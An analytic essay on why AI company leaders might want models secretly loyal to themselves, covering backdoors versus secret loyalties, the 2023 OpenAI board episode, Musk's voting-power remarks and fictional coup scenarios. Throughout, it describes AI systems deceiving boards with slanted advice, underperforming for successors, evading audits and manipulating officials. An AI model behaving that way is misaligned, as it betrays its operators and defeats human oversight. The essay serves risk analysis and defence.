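# Why AI company leaders might want models secretly loyal to themselves

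## What is a secretly loyal model, and why do coup analyses point to company leaders?

A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance one actor's interests that someone deliberately trains into an AI model without telling the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state, a corporation or a single person. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, using advanced AI in place of human supporters. Analysts of such coups have identified the leaders of companies at the frontier of AI development as especially likely principals.

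Much of the discussion goes back to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar), which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a danger expected from systems far more capable than those of 2025. Neither it nor later work reports a case of an executive ordering a secretly loyal model.

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train a model by adjusting a vast set of internal numbers until it answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks the way they want. Some of them publish a model specification, which sets out how their models should behave and whose instructions take priority. A secretly loyal model would appear to follow this document. "Loyalty" here refers to the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

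### Secret loyalty and its neighbours

Suppose a company licenses a model to a defence ministry, where officials use it to compare bids, draft rules and check software. The model is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive if it tilts this work in his favour whenever it can do so unnoticed. It might recommend a supplier he part-owns one week and soften a rule that would have hurt him the next. Nobody mentioned the supplier or the rule during training. The model was trained to favour him and finds opportunities to do so on its own.

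Now suppose the same chief executive replaces his research staff with AI agents that take orders only from him, and the board knows this. Davidson and colleagues call this singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group, whereas human staff would have had divided loyalties. It may be alarming, but the board can at least see it and object.

Exclusive access is also different from secret loyalty, because it concerns who can use a model and leaves open whom the model serves. A chief executive and two deputies have exclusive access if only they can use a system far better at hacking and political strategy than any other, while the rest of the company uses a weaker one. The stronger system might work just as well for anyone else who got the password.

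The last related concept is the ordinary backdoor, a fixed behaviour set off by a trigger. For example, a model might write sound code until a request mentions the year 2026, and then insert a security flaw. Kwon (2026), in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, uses this example and distinguishes backdoors from secret loyalties by who decides the details. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the response during training. Researchers have built more sophisticated backdoors, with triggers that vary between inputs or respond to a topic instead of an exact phrase, but the attacker still chooses the response in advance. With a secret loyalty, the attacker supplies only a general goal. The model then has to represent who the principal is and what he wants, recognise an opportunity, weigh the chance of detection and choose a suitable action.

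The boundary is less clean than this makes it sound. Kwon allows for secret loyalties that lie dormant until someone gives a password, and these share a trigger with the ordinary backdoor even though what follows is open-ended. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define the term broadly enough to take in the whole range. For them a model is secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. They name an executive at an AI company among the possible principals, alongside hostile states and other powerful actors. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises the two scales on which they place such models. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to continuous assessment of every situation by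 the model. Action breadth runs from a single response that the attacker specified to whatever the model judges useful at the time. Crossing the two gives four corners:

| | The attacker fixed the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| **A narrow trigger** | After a code word, the model inserts one particular flaw that helps the principal | After a code word, the model does whatever would help the principal most |
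| **Any situation** | When the model judges the moment right, it suppresses one particular kind of warning | The model looks for openings in all its work and picks its own response |

The top left corner is hard to distinguish from an ordinary backdoor that happens to benefit someone. Davidson and colleagues would exclude it because they reserve "secret loyalty" for systems that reliably and flexibly pursue their true controllers' interests, not systems with a few abnormal behaviours chosen beforehand. Their stricter usage seems better suited to questions of motive. A leader worried about his own position can't know years ahead which vote, lawsuit or statute will threaten it, so a fixed response to a fixed signal would be of limited use to him. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* also treats loyalties at the broad ends of the two scales as the most concerning.

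That essay defines a secretly loyal system as one that advances its principal's interests in a way concealed from other legitimate actors, "including the AI developer". But if the principal runs the developer, then somebody at the developer knows. The definition still works if "the developer" means the company as an institution (its board, safety staff and engineers) and the leader hides the loyalty from them. Concealment also distinguishes a secret loyalty from one that a company openly writes into its specification. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that hidden ones call for technical defences because their makers design them to escape that scrutiny.

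### The argument from cooperation

Davidson and colleagues begin with the old observation that nobody rules alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and a workforce, and any of them can refuse. One example they cite is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. They also point to soldiers who decline to join coups and employees who expose their companies' misconduct.

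Very small forces have sometimes carried out coups. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But those plotters still depended on a far larger number of armed people staying out of it, whether from fear, confusion or sympathy. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. The authors think this is because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too, which leaves anyone planning a coup with nobody to recruit.

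AI could remove the need to recruit anybody. The authors consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and can also control robots that do physical work. They cite forecasts by researchers and company heads, and think it plausible enough to plan for that such systems will arrive within five or ten years.

They also estimate how many artificial workers one company might command. By 2030, on a projection they borrow from the research group Epoch AI, the largest AI company could have computing power of roughly 10²³ operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI systems matched human performance for the same amount of computation, the company could run between a million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) of them at once, around the clock. The authors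 lean towards the upper end. A range this wide isn't much of a forecast, but the argument holds even at the lower end, since a million experts would already far outnumber the staff of any AI company.

Three risk factors follow, all of which appeared in the earlier examples about the chief executive. First, leaders could use AI systems singularly loyal to them to replace people who might refuse to cooperate. Second, systems that appear to serve an institution could be secretly loyal to someone else. Third, a few people could gain exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match or check. Singular and secret loyalties endanger a state mainly once its government and armed forces rely on the AI systems involved. Exclusive access is dangerous even without that reliance, because a small group could use superior AI to hack into military systems or build its own weapons.

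The authors think each factor makes the others worse. An AI workforce that openly obeys one person could build hidden loyalties into the next generation of models on his orders. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI researchers could conceal a loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. A secretly loyal system could also do its best work for its principal and hold back when helping others, which would give him nearly exclusive access to its full abilities even if everyone used the product.

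### Why an executive?

Davidson and colleagues say an AI system could be secretly loyal to an executive at a leading AI project, a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. They think the executive is the most likely of the four.

Coup analyses point to company leaders partly because executives have wide latitude in how they run their companies. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, claiming that monitoring slows him down or creates legal liability. He could also direct computing power to his own projects, and employees would find it hard to stop him. When the report came out, many employees of AI companies could use "helpful-only" models, internal versions trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. Its authors expect companies to give fewer people access as capabilities grow more dangerous, but they doubt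 that the restrictions will apply to top executives.

An executive also has easier access to the training process. A foreign intelligence service or a rogue engineer who wanted to tamper with a model would first have to gain access to that process and then hide from the people in charge of it, whereas the chief executive is already in charge.

The report's main reason, though, concerns future AI development. Training a leading model currently takes many human researchers, any of whom might notice something odd and report it. If AI systems took over that research, few people would be left to notice. A chief executive could then direct these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and that generation could do the same for the one after.

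A company can end up with a secretly loyal model without anyone plotting it at the outset. In one illustrative scenario, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The decision looks like ordinary corporate impatience, but it leaves the company with a system that would comply if an executive later asked it to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, as long as no law clearly forbade it.

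One could add a reason that the authors leave implicit. A president can press quite openly for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief, and will find lawyers to back the demand. The head of a private company has no such claim on an army or a ministry. If he wanted their systems to answer to him, he would have to hide it, so secrecy is worth more to him than to a head of state. (The distinction blurs if the government takes charge of AI development, and the authors note that officials might then become project executives in all but name.)

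"Likeliest" here means likeliest of the four candidates, assuming that somebody plants a loyalty at all. The ranking is based mainly on how easily each could do it, and no survey or record of cases supports it. Ranking the same four by how badly they might want a secretly loyal model could well give a different order, since a hostile state has obvious reasons to want influence over a rival's military software.

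Security research has not settled on company leaders as the likely attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers defences against backdoors and secret loyalties, profiles four kinds of attacker: nation states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals nobody intended. It lists ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as insiders' motives, and treats insiders as limited to their own access and expertise. This describes an embittered engineer well but a chief executive poorly, because he has the whole company's resources behind him. The paper's list of motives also omits the wish to keep his job or to keep control of what he has built.

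### Motive, means and opportunity

Prosecutors often divide the case against a suspect into motive, means and opportunity, which is also useful here. A company leader has the means to plant a secret loyalty if he can get a model trained to have it and the loyalty works. He has the opportunity if circumstances would let him do it without anyone finding out and stopping him. His motive is whatever makes him want to do it. People easily confuse these, because a leader who could do something alarming starts to seem like one who would.

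Evidence that secret loyalties are feasible has grown since April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues judged that the deception researchers had so far trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and that slipping a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. A year later, Kwon and colleagues reported proof-of-concept loyalties, in models whose internal numbers are public, that evade black-box auditing (testing a model only by its inputs and outputs). It is unclear how far this result extends to broad, self-directed loyalties. In a solo essay on attackers who tamper with training data, Kwon expects such a loyalty to be harder to instil than a simple backdoor. A commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that large models already know who the famous principals are and what they would want. Kwon agreed that models have this knowledge, but replied that instilling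 a robust disposition to act on it is the hard part, and called the size of the gap an empirical question. A leader who controls the whole training process would face fewer obstacles than these attackers, who can only tamper with data.

*AI-Enabled Coups* covers opportunity much more fully. It discusses automated research with few human witnesses, auditors whose tools lag behind the company's, and the fact that, when the report appeared, companies did not have to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Its remedies also mostly address opportunity: audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and access to strong models for many independent parties.

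The paper says little about motive. A footnote makes "no claims about the prevalence" of people who would seize power in this way, but argues that the threat deserves a response despite that uncertainty. It lists some possible motivations, including personal aggrandisement, advancing an ideology, and the belief that holding back would lead to something intolerable, such as a global catastrophe. Elsewhere, the paper observes that obedient AI would serve an executive's immediate interests whether or not he ever meant to seize power. This gives him a direct motive to make AI loyal to him alone, but only an indirect one to keep that loyalty secret. In the paper's most developed case, which is fictional, Nathan Reeves heads a US government AI project and fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons. An AI adviser that only he can consult proposes making all future systems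 secretly loyal to him. Reeves, whose initial concern is something close to a scruple, eventually declares himself head of state.

Coup analyses also give reasons for leaders not to want secretly loyal models. A leader who installs obedient systems sets a precedent for successors, and one who cares about preventing later tyranny may prefer firm rules, much as George Washington declined to seek a third term. Since nobody can be sure of ending up in control, even powerful people have reason to support safeguards.

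In defending those safeguards, the authors suggest that leaders might contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity to do so. If so, motive depends partly on opportunity. A chief executive might sincerely not want a personally loyal AI workforce while his researchers are human and his board is watching, but come to want one after AI replaces the researchers and the board stops watching. The authors offer no cases to support this conjecture, but it would explain why they say so much about opportunity and so little about motive without thinking their argument incomplete.

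The search for a company leader's motive should probably start with aims more modest than seizing power. Davidson and colleagues themselves think the most plausible scenarios begin with someone who wants a much more moderate amount of power. In Kastner's October 2025 scenario, for instance, a company leader faces a government takeover. Writers mostly attribute defensive or incremental motives like these to company leaders, and four matter most. A chief executive whose board can dismiss him might want models that would make dismissal damaging or useless. One who expects the state to take control of his company's AI, whether through a mandatory oversight committee, full nationalisation or something in between, might want models that would keep serving him afterwards. If AI systems come to do most of the research that produces new AI, a leader might want them to answer to him personally. And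 because those systems would train their replacements, he might hope that a loyalty planted once would pass to every later generation.

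## Could a secret loyalty protect a chief executive from removal by the board?

A board of directors can end a chief executive's authority with one vote. After that he can no longer sign contracts, instruct staff or log in to the company's systems. But the vote doesn't change the dispositions that the company's models acquired in training. If a model had learned to favour him, it would keep doing so until somebody noticed and retrained or withdrew it. A leader who expected trouble with his directors might therefore see a secret loyalty as insurance, though he would have to arrange it while he still had the job.

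A secretly loyal model would give a chief executive little protection unless the company depended heavily on it. A model that tidies up emails could do almost nothing for a dismissed chief executive, but one that carries out most of the research and writes the summaries directors read before they vote could help considerably. The directors must also be unaware of the loyalty, or they would act against the model before removing him.

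Davidson and colleagues supply most of the parts of this argument, although they write mainly about the seizure of states. Besides holding back when it works for others, they say, a secretly loyal system could mislead its principal's opponents on technical and strategic questions. In an appendix of suggested rules, they propose that AI in private companies shouldn't help executives weaken oversight by the board or the shareholders. If one applies their reasoning to a boardroom, a loyalty could protect a chief executive in four ways:

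- **Early warning.** Directors who want to remove someone have to compare notes, consult lawyers and sound out a successor. A model that handles the company's correspondence might notice this and tell him, which would give him time to win a director over.
- **Slanted advice.** Directors may ask the model how the company is doing or what a change of leader would cost. It could describe his record generously and dwell on the legal risks of dismissing him, with each answer defensible on its own.
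- **Poor performance for a replacement.** Research slows down under the new chief executive, products slip, and the board begins to think it made a mistake.
- **Continued obedience.** The model keeps serving him after he has gone, for instance by favouring his next company, so that he loses the title but keeps some of the power.

A secretly loyal model could prevent a chief executive's dismissal by warning him early or giving slanted advice. If he were dismissed anyway, the model could perform poorly for his replacement, but that could at best help to reverse the decision. If it kept obeying him, that would be useful to him even if he never came back.

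### The dismissal of November 2023

The closest thing to a test of the argument is Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It shows what determines whether a dismissal lasts, although the story involves no secretly loyal model.

OpenAI's board announced on Friday 17 November 2023 that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and an ally of Altman, lost the chairmanship of the board. The four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The board belonged to a non-profit that governed the whole organisation, and its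 independent members held no shares, so on paper it was unusually free to dismiss a chief executive.

The decision held for four days. Within two days the directors had also replaced Murati. OpenAI's staff then warned the board in a letter that they "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Three directors were still holding out. The next day OpenAI decided to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

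Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, having put in some $13 billion since 2019. While other investors worked to bring Altman back, Microsoft signalled that it wouldn't stand in the way, South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported. How hard Microsoft pushed for Altman's return is still disputed. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company and Altman over its turn to profit-making, and many of the participants testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, but McCauley remembered him wanting to restore things to how they had been. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* gives both versions, along with Nadella's remark that he had been very worried about a mass departure of staff. Whatever he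 said to the directors, his offer of jobs mattered because it let the employees leave together and keep working under the same boss.

The testimony also suggests that people wanted Altman back without necessarily trusting him. Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a consistent pattern of lying. He nonetheless signed the letter calling for Altman's return, because he feared for the company's survival. Murati described Altman as at times deceptive, but also said that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. OpenAI, she testified, "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", in the account given by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). (Altman rejected these descriptions of him. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with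 Elon Musk* (2026) quotes him calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".)

A special committee of the reconstituted board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews. According to OpenAI's published summary, it found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from worries about product safety or finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct didn't require his removal, and that the directors hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't keep the company together afterwards. The staff's threat to leave did most to reverse the decision, and Microsoft and the other investors made that threat more serious.

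Early warning looks like the most valuable of the four protections a loyal model could have given Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors acted hastily and without telling key stakeholders beforehand, but Sutskever had been preparing for about a year and had produced a document that reportedly ran to 52 pages. A model with access to Sutskever's files could have alerted Altman months ahead.

Slanted advice is harder to judge. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what their chief executive told them, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that management had released ChatGPT without properly informing it. Directors in that position might well turn to an AI system for an independent account of the company. If the system were secretly loyal to the chief executive, it would mislead them just when they were trying to check what he had told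 them. Davidson and colleagues list the board among the trusted parties who should have the same access to powerful AI as a project's executives. This would be a partial remedy, because directors could put their own questions to the strongest systems, but they would also need a second system from elsewhere to compare the answers with.

The other two protections would have added almost nothing in 2023. Nearly the whole staff was threatening to resign, so Altman didn't need a model to underperform for his replacement. He also didn't need a model to keep obeying him, because Microsoft was offering him a new laboratory to run.

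### Who holds the leverage once AI does the work?

If the same quarrel broke out at a company where AI systems did nearly all the research and engineering, and the few dozen remaining people threatened to resign, the directors could let them go. The AI systems would stay, and if they simply obeyed whoever held the office of chief executive, they would take instructions from the new one. One of the directors' fallback plans in 2023 would also be much more practical. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors had met OpenAI's rival Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. New managers would be of limited use if all of a company's staff had left, but here they would still have the AI systems to do the work.

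So automation would by itself make boards stronger against chief executives whom the staff like. This complicates the argument that AI frees leaders from people who might refuse to cooperate, which Tom Davidson also makes about heads of state in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on an AI safety podcast. In a company, dependence on people can also protect a leader. Altman kept his job because his employees were hard to replace and wanted him back. A chief executive who replaces such employees with AI gives up that protection, and might want something to put in its place. (One whom the staff dislike gives up nothing, since they would never have walked out for him.)

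A chief executive could try to recreate the threat of a staff walkout openly, by having an AI workforce that everyone knows will work only for him. The directors would then understand that dismissing him would mean losing that workforce, much as OpenAI's directors came to understand that they could lose most of their staff after dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023. But the directors would see the arrangement coming and could refuse to allow it. Keeping the loyalty secret would prevent them from refusing, but it would also remove the threat, because a danger they don't know about can't deter them from dismissing him.

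The staff letter worked because it was public. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that they have already won, typically by capturing a radio station and announcing it. At OpenAI, the number of signatures passed 500, then 700, and each new name similarly made it safer for the next person to sign and harder for a director to believe that the company would recover. A hidden loyalty can't influence people in this way because they can't see it.

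A secret loyalty might still matter once a dispute had begun. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if a tenth of a country's military AI systems secretly served the plotter and the rest were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Similarly, if two people both claimed to be a company's chief executive, most of its AI systems might stand aside while a few quietly helped one of them. This would require a real dispute over who was in charge. There was no such dispute in 2023, when people disagreed about whether the board should have dismissed Altman, but not about whether it had the power to.

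### Managerial entrenchment

In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that a manager can make himself hard to dismiss through "manager-specific investments", which are worth more to the company under him than under any replacement. He may choose them even when other investments would serve the shareholders better. Besides protecting his job, they let him obtain higher pay and more freedom to set strategy.

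Let V be the company's value under the present manager and R its value under the best available replacement. Leaving aside severance and the cost of a search, directors who care only about value will keep him as long as V − R is larger than the extra pay and perks he takes. A manager who wants to stay therefore tries to increase V − R, which isn't the same as increasing V.

Suppose a company can pursue one of two plans. The first would make it worth $100 billion whoever is in charge. The second would make it worth $95 billion under the present chief executive, who knows that line of business well, and $70 billion under anyone else. Shareholders would prefer the first plan, but a chief executive who fears for his job would prefer the second. It would make the company worth $5 billion less, but replacing him would then reduce its value by another $25 billion.

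A secret loyalty that made models work badly for a successor would also widen the gap, but it wouldn't deter the board from removing the present leader, because directors act on what they believe R to be. If the company is worth $100 billion under him and the loyalty would cut this to $70 billion under anyone else, V − R is $30 billion, which looks even better for him than the second plan. But directors who don't know about the loyalty would expect a replacement to run a $100 billion company too, so they would see no gap. They would dismiss him as readily as before and discover the $30 billion loss afterwards.

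The argument that a secret loyalty would protect a chief executive from dismissal has a serious weakness, because the board can't be deterred by something it doesn't know about. Ordinary entrenchment is visible to the board before it votes, whereas a secret loyalty would take effect only afterwards, and perhaps slowly. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, they faced the loss of almost their entire staff within one weekend. If a model loyal to the former chief executive did worse AI research instead, the decline might take months to show up, and the directors might blame the new chief executive, bad luck or the technology before they thought of asking the old one back. By then the company might have retrained the model for unrelated reasons or replaced it.

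A chief executive could somewhat deter the board from removing him, without disclosing the secret loyalty, if directors came to believe from experience that things went badly whenever he was away. They would see him as indispensable without knowing why. Many chief executives already have this reputation, deserved or not, without having tampered with anything.

The theory also assumes that an investment is hard to undo and gives the board no grounds for complaint. A chief executive who pushes his company into the business he knows best may be wasting shareholders' money, but he can defend that decision at a board meeting, whereas he couldn't defend a secret loyalty. If the directors discovered one, they could have it trained out of the model or go back to an earlier version, and they would have an excellent reason to dismiss the person responsible. The loyalty could therefore cause the dismissal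 it was meant to prevent, and whether it could ever be worth that risk is a separate question.

Entrenchment theory therefore explains why a chief executive might want a secretly loyal model better than it explains how the model would protect them. It gives good reason to expect that some managers will sacrifice part of their company's value to keep their jobs, but it also predicts that they will do so in ways directors can see. It doesn't cover early warning or slanted advice, which change what the chief executive and the directors know without changing V or R. These two protections also gain the most from secrecy, because directors who knew that a model reported to the chief executive would stop confiding in it.

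### Musk and the "robot army"

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has publicly described his worry about being dismissed. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. On a call with investors on 22 October 2025, Musk said that his main concern about his share of the votes was whether someone could force him out after he had built a huge "robot army". He said he wanted "a strong influence" over the robots, though not control, and wasn't comfortable building them without it. The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important* reproduces these remarks from *Wired*.

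At the end of the call, Musk interrupted his finance chief to return to the subject of his voting power. He wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions, he said, but not so many that nobody could dismiss him if he went "insane", as Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) also records. He thought around 25 per cent was right. He saw the danger as coming from ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise shareholders how to vote, and complained that many index funds simply follow their recommendations. Both firms had opposed the pay package that would give him the extra shares.

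Musk assumed that the robots would belong to Tesla and obey it, so anyone who removed him from the company would also take away his control of them. Robots built to be loyal to him personally would stay under his control even if he were removed. Instead, he asked for shares, in front of the investors who would have to approve them.

Tesla's shareholders approved the pay package on 6 November 2025, with 75 per cent in favour on the preliminary count (Michigan Public, 2025). It could bring Musk as much as $1 trillion in stock over ten years, or $878 billion after payments he has to make, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's $1T Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* (2025). It could also raise his stake from 13 per cent to about a quarter. To get all of it, he has to meet targets including a company valuation of $8.5 trillion, a million robotaxis in service and a million Optimus robots delivered.

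His remarks are fairly good evidence that the motive exists. The head of a company building advanced AI said that the prospect of dismissal made him reluctant to create powerful machines he might then lose. The evidence is imperfect because he was arguing for the largest pay package in corporate history at the time, and a worry about control sounds better than a wish for more money. He was also talking about robots and shares, and did not say how Tesla would train the robots or whom they would obey.

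The episode also suggests that a leader may not need secrecy. Musk said what he wanted and why, and three-quarters of the votes supported him. A leader who can get protection by asking for it has little reason to hide a loyalty in a model. However, few chief executives have Musk's following among shareholders, and even he didn't get full protection. He receives the extra shares only if the targets are met, and with a quarter of the votes he could still be outvoted. If his remark about going insane was sincere, he didn't want full protection from dismissal.

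### Leaders with little to insure against

Whether the head of a leading AI company risks dismissal depends on who holds the votes. As of October 2026, Altman answers to the board of OpenAI's commercial arm, whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove. Dario Amodei answers to the board of Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the directors. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind as an employee of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, so its board can't realistically remove him. Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns his AI company xAI, but not at Tesla.

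The main objection to this argument is that leaders may not need a secret loyalty to keep their jobs. Zuckerberg, and Musk at SpaceX, are very unlikely to be removed by their directors because they are protected by share structures that are legal, public and much more dependable than a trained disposition in a model. On the October call, Musk envied founders who had arranged such shares before their companies went public, and complained that Tesla could no longer do so. The motive is therefore confined to leaders like Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who answer to somebody else. Of these, only Altman is known to have been dismissed, and he became more secure afterward by ordinary means. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo was still on the board in March 2024, when its members unanimously declared Altman the right leader and gave him back his seat. The same board also set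 up a whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, which would make a hidden scheme somewhat riskier.

The objection is strong but doesn't eliminate the motive. Leaders who can't be sure of their directors' support run some of the most capable AI projects. Their position may also weaken as AI replaces employees who would have defended them. And a majority of the votes protects a leader only from removal by directors and shareholders. Musk sued to have a court remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, and the case failed only when a jury rejected it in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A government that wanted control of a company's AI wouldn't need the shareholders' consent either, so Zuckerberg's votes wouldn't protect him from one.

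## Could a secret loyalty keep a leader in control after a government takeover?

If an AI company's models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, that loyalty would survive a government takeover, just as it would survive his dismissal. The government can acquire the company's shares, move into its offices, run its data centres and choose who makes decisions there, but it would have only formal control over some of what the models do, while the former chief executive kept some control in practice. The same would be true if the state left him in place under a committee of officials.

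The argument is stronger here than it is for a board, because it doesn't depend on deterrence. A leader who thinks the state will take his company whatever he does only wants the models to keep obeying him afterwards. He also stands to gain more, because the state would probably use the models in its ministries, intelligence agencies and armed forces rather than inside one company.

The leader would have to plant the loyalty before the takeover, guessing what the government would do. If the government later locked him out of the building, he might be unable to instruct the models, especially once they ran on classified networks. A loyalty that needed a password from him would be worthless in that case, so he would need models that advanced his interests broadly and without his instructions.

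### The chief executive who acts first

Alex Kastner turned this reasoning into a story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in October 2025. The story is set at OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the world in AI.

By July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers, all better than any human. Its chief executive founded the company to cure cancer, fix climate change and perhaps abolish death. The government frustrates him because it still treats AI as an ordinary technology, and he expects officials to panic when they see the next generation. They might nationalise OpenBrain, regulate it out of existence or use its AI for their own political ends. He wants the best future for humanity, but he also likes being in control. Kastner writes that his "nobler and baser motivations" lead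 him to the same conclusion, that the government mustn't push him aside.

Because both motives lead to the same action, he can protect his own position and think of it as a duty. If they conflicted, he would have some reason to ask which was driving him. Outsiders would find his motive just as hard to identify, because a chief executive who warns that politicians would misuse his technology would use the same words whether he was sincere, self-interested or both.

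In August he is briefing officials every week and hearing more and more calls for oversight. He tries to hold them off by talking about slower progress and the race with China, but he feels he is running out of time. So he has the AI systems that do most of OpenBrain's research make its next models secretly loyal to him. He thinks it better to act now and decide later how, or whether, to use them.

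This postponement may be the most believable part of the story. Few people could resolve to rule a country, but keeping an option open is much easier, particularly when it is about to expire. The chief executive doesn't have to think of himself as a usurper when he takes the decisive step. The step feels provisional to him, but once the training is finished he has deceived everyone and risks discovery, even if the government never takes over.

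In the story, the takeover comes when the president sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, which reports to him and decides by vote. OpenBrain's chief executive has a seat on it but loses his special access to the company's systems. The committee takes advice from Agent-4, the model that is secretly loyal to him. When other members consider grabbing more power, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the dangers. The president then uses emergency powers to give OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power. The rivals' chief executives are suspicious and demand audits, which find nothing. By the end of the story, OpenBrain's chief executive is secretly governing the country, and the president has only ceremonial power.

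The takeover he dreaded therefore makes him stronger, because the state combines the country's AI into one system that is loyal to him. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario, the government also takes partial control of AI and sets up a committee. The chief executive in that ending had not made the AI loyal to himself beforehand, so he is only one of several people with a say.

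### What the story takes for granted

Kastner assumes that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, but that checking which goals a system has is harder than instilling them, so nobody discovers the plot. Kastner also assumes that one company in one country has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is power-hungry and will take over given the chance.

The first two are in tension, as Kastner admits. If nobody can tell what goals a system has, its makers can't easily be sure they gave it the right ones, and the chief executive might be relying on a system that only pretends to be loyal.

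The rivals' audits fail because the scenario assumes OpenBrain has a commanding lead. If several companies had systems of similar strength, the rivals could test OpenBrain's models more effectively, and the government could use a second system to check the first one's advice. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would also limit what any one hidden loyalty could achieve.

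The last assumption matters most for motive, because Kastner builds the motive into the story and leaves readers to judge how dubious that is. The scenario illustrates how fear of a takeover might move a certain kind of person to act, but it isn't evidence that such people run AI companies.

But Kastner may have assumed more than the plot needs. The chief executive starts out defensive, and his megalomania develops only once he is winning. Someone who couldn't bear to be sidelined might take the same first step, but he would need more ambition to later get rid of competitors and replace the president's advisers with his own people.

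In a footnote, Kastner adds that such a plot is less likely if making AI safe requires a slowdown coordinated by the government, because officials would already be watching the company closely. Early oversight leaves the leader little opportunity, but if he can see it coming for months, he has a reason to act before it begins.

### The official who distrusts his own government

Taking AI away from private companies wouldn't necessarily remove the motive for making models secretly loyal. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional scenario in which the US government launches Project Prometheus in 2030, puts the most advanced AI development and its computing power under a single authority, and appoints Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves has no reason to fear a government takeover, because it has already happened and the government put him in charge.

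Reeves fears what the Pentagon will do with his work, so he has the AI systems that replaced his researchers plant secret loyalties to him. The armed forces then deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that serve him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

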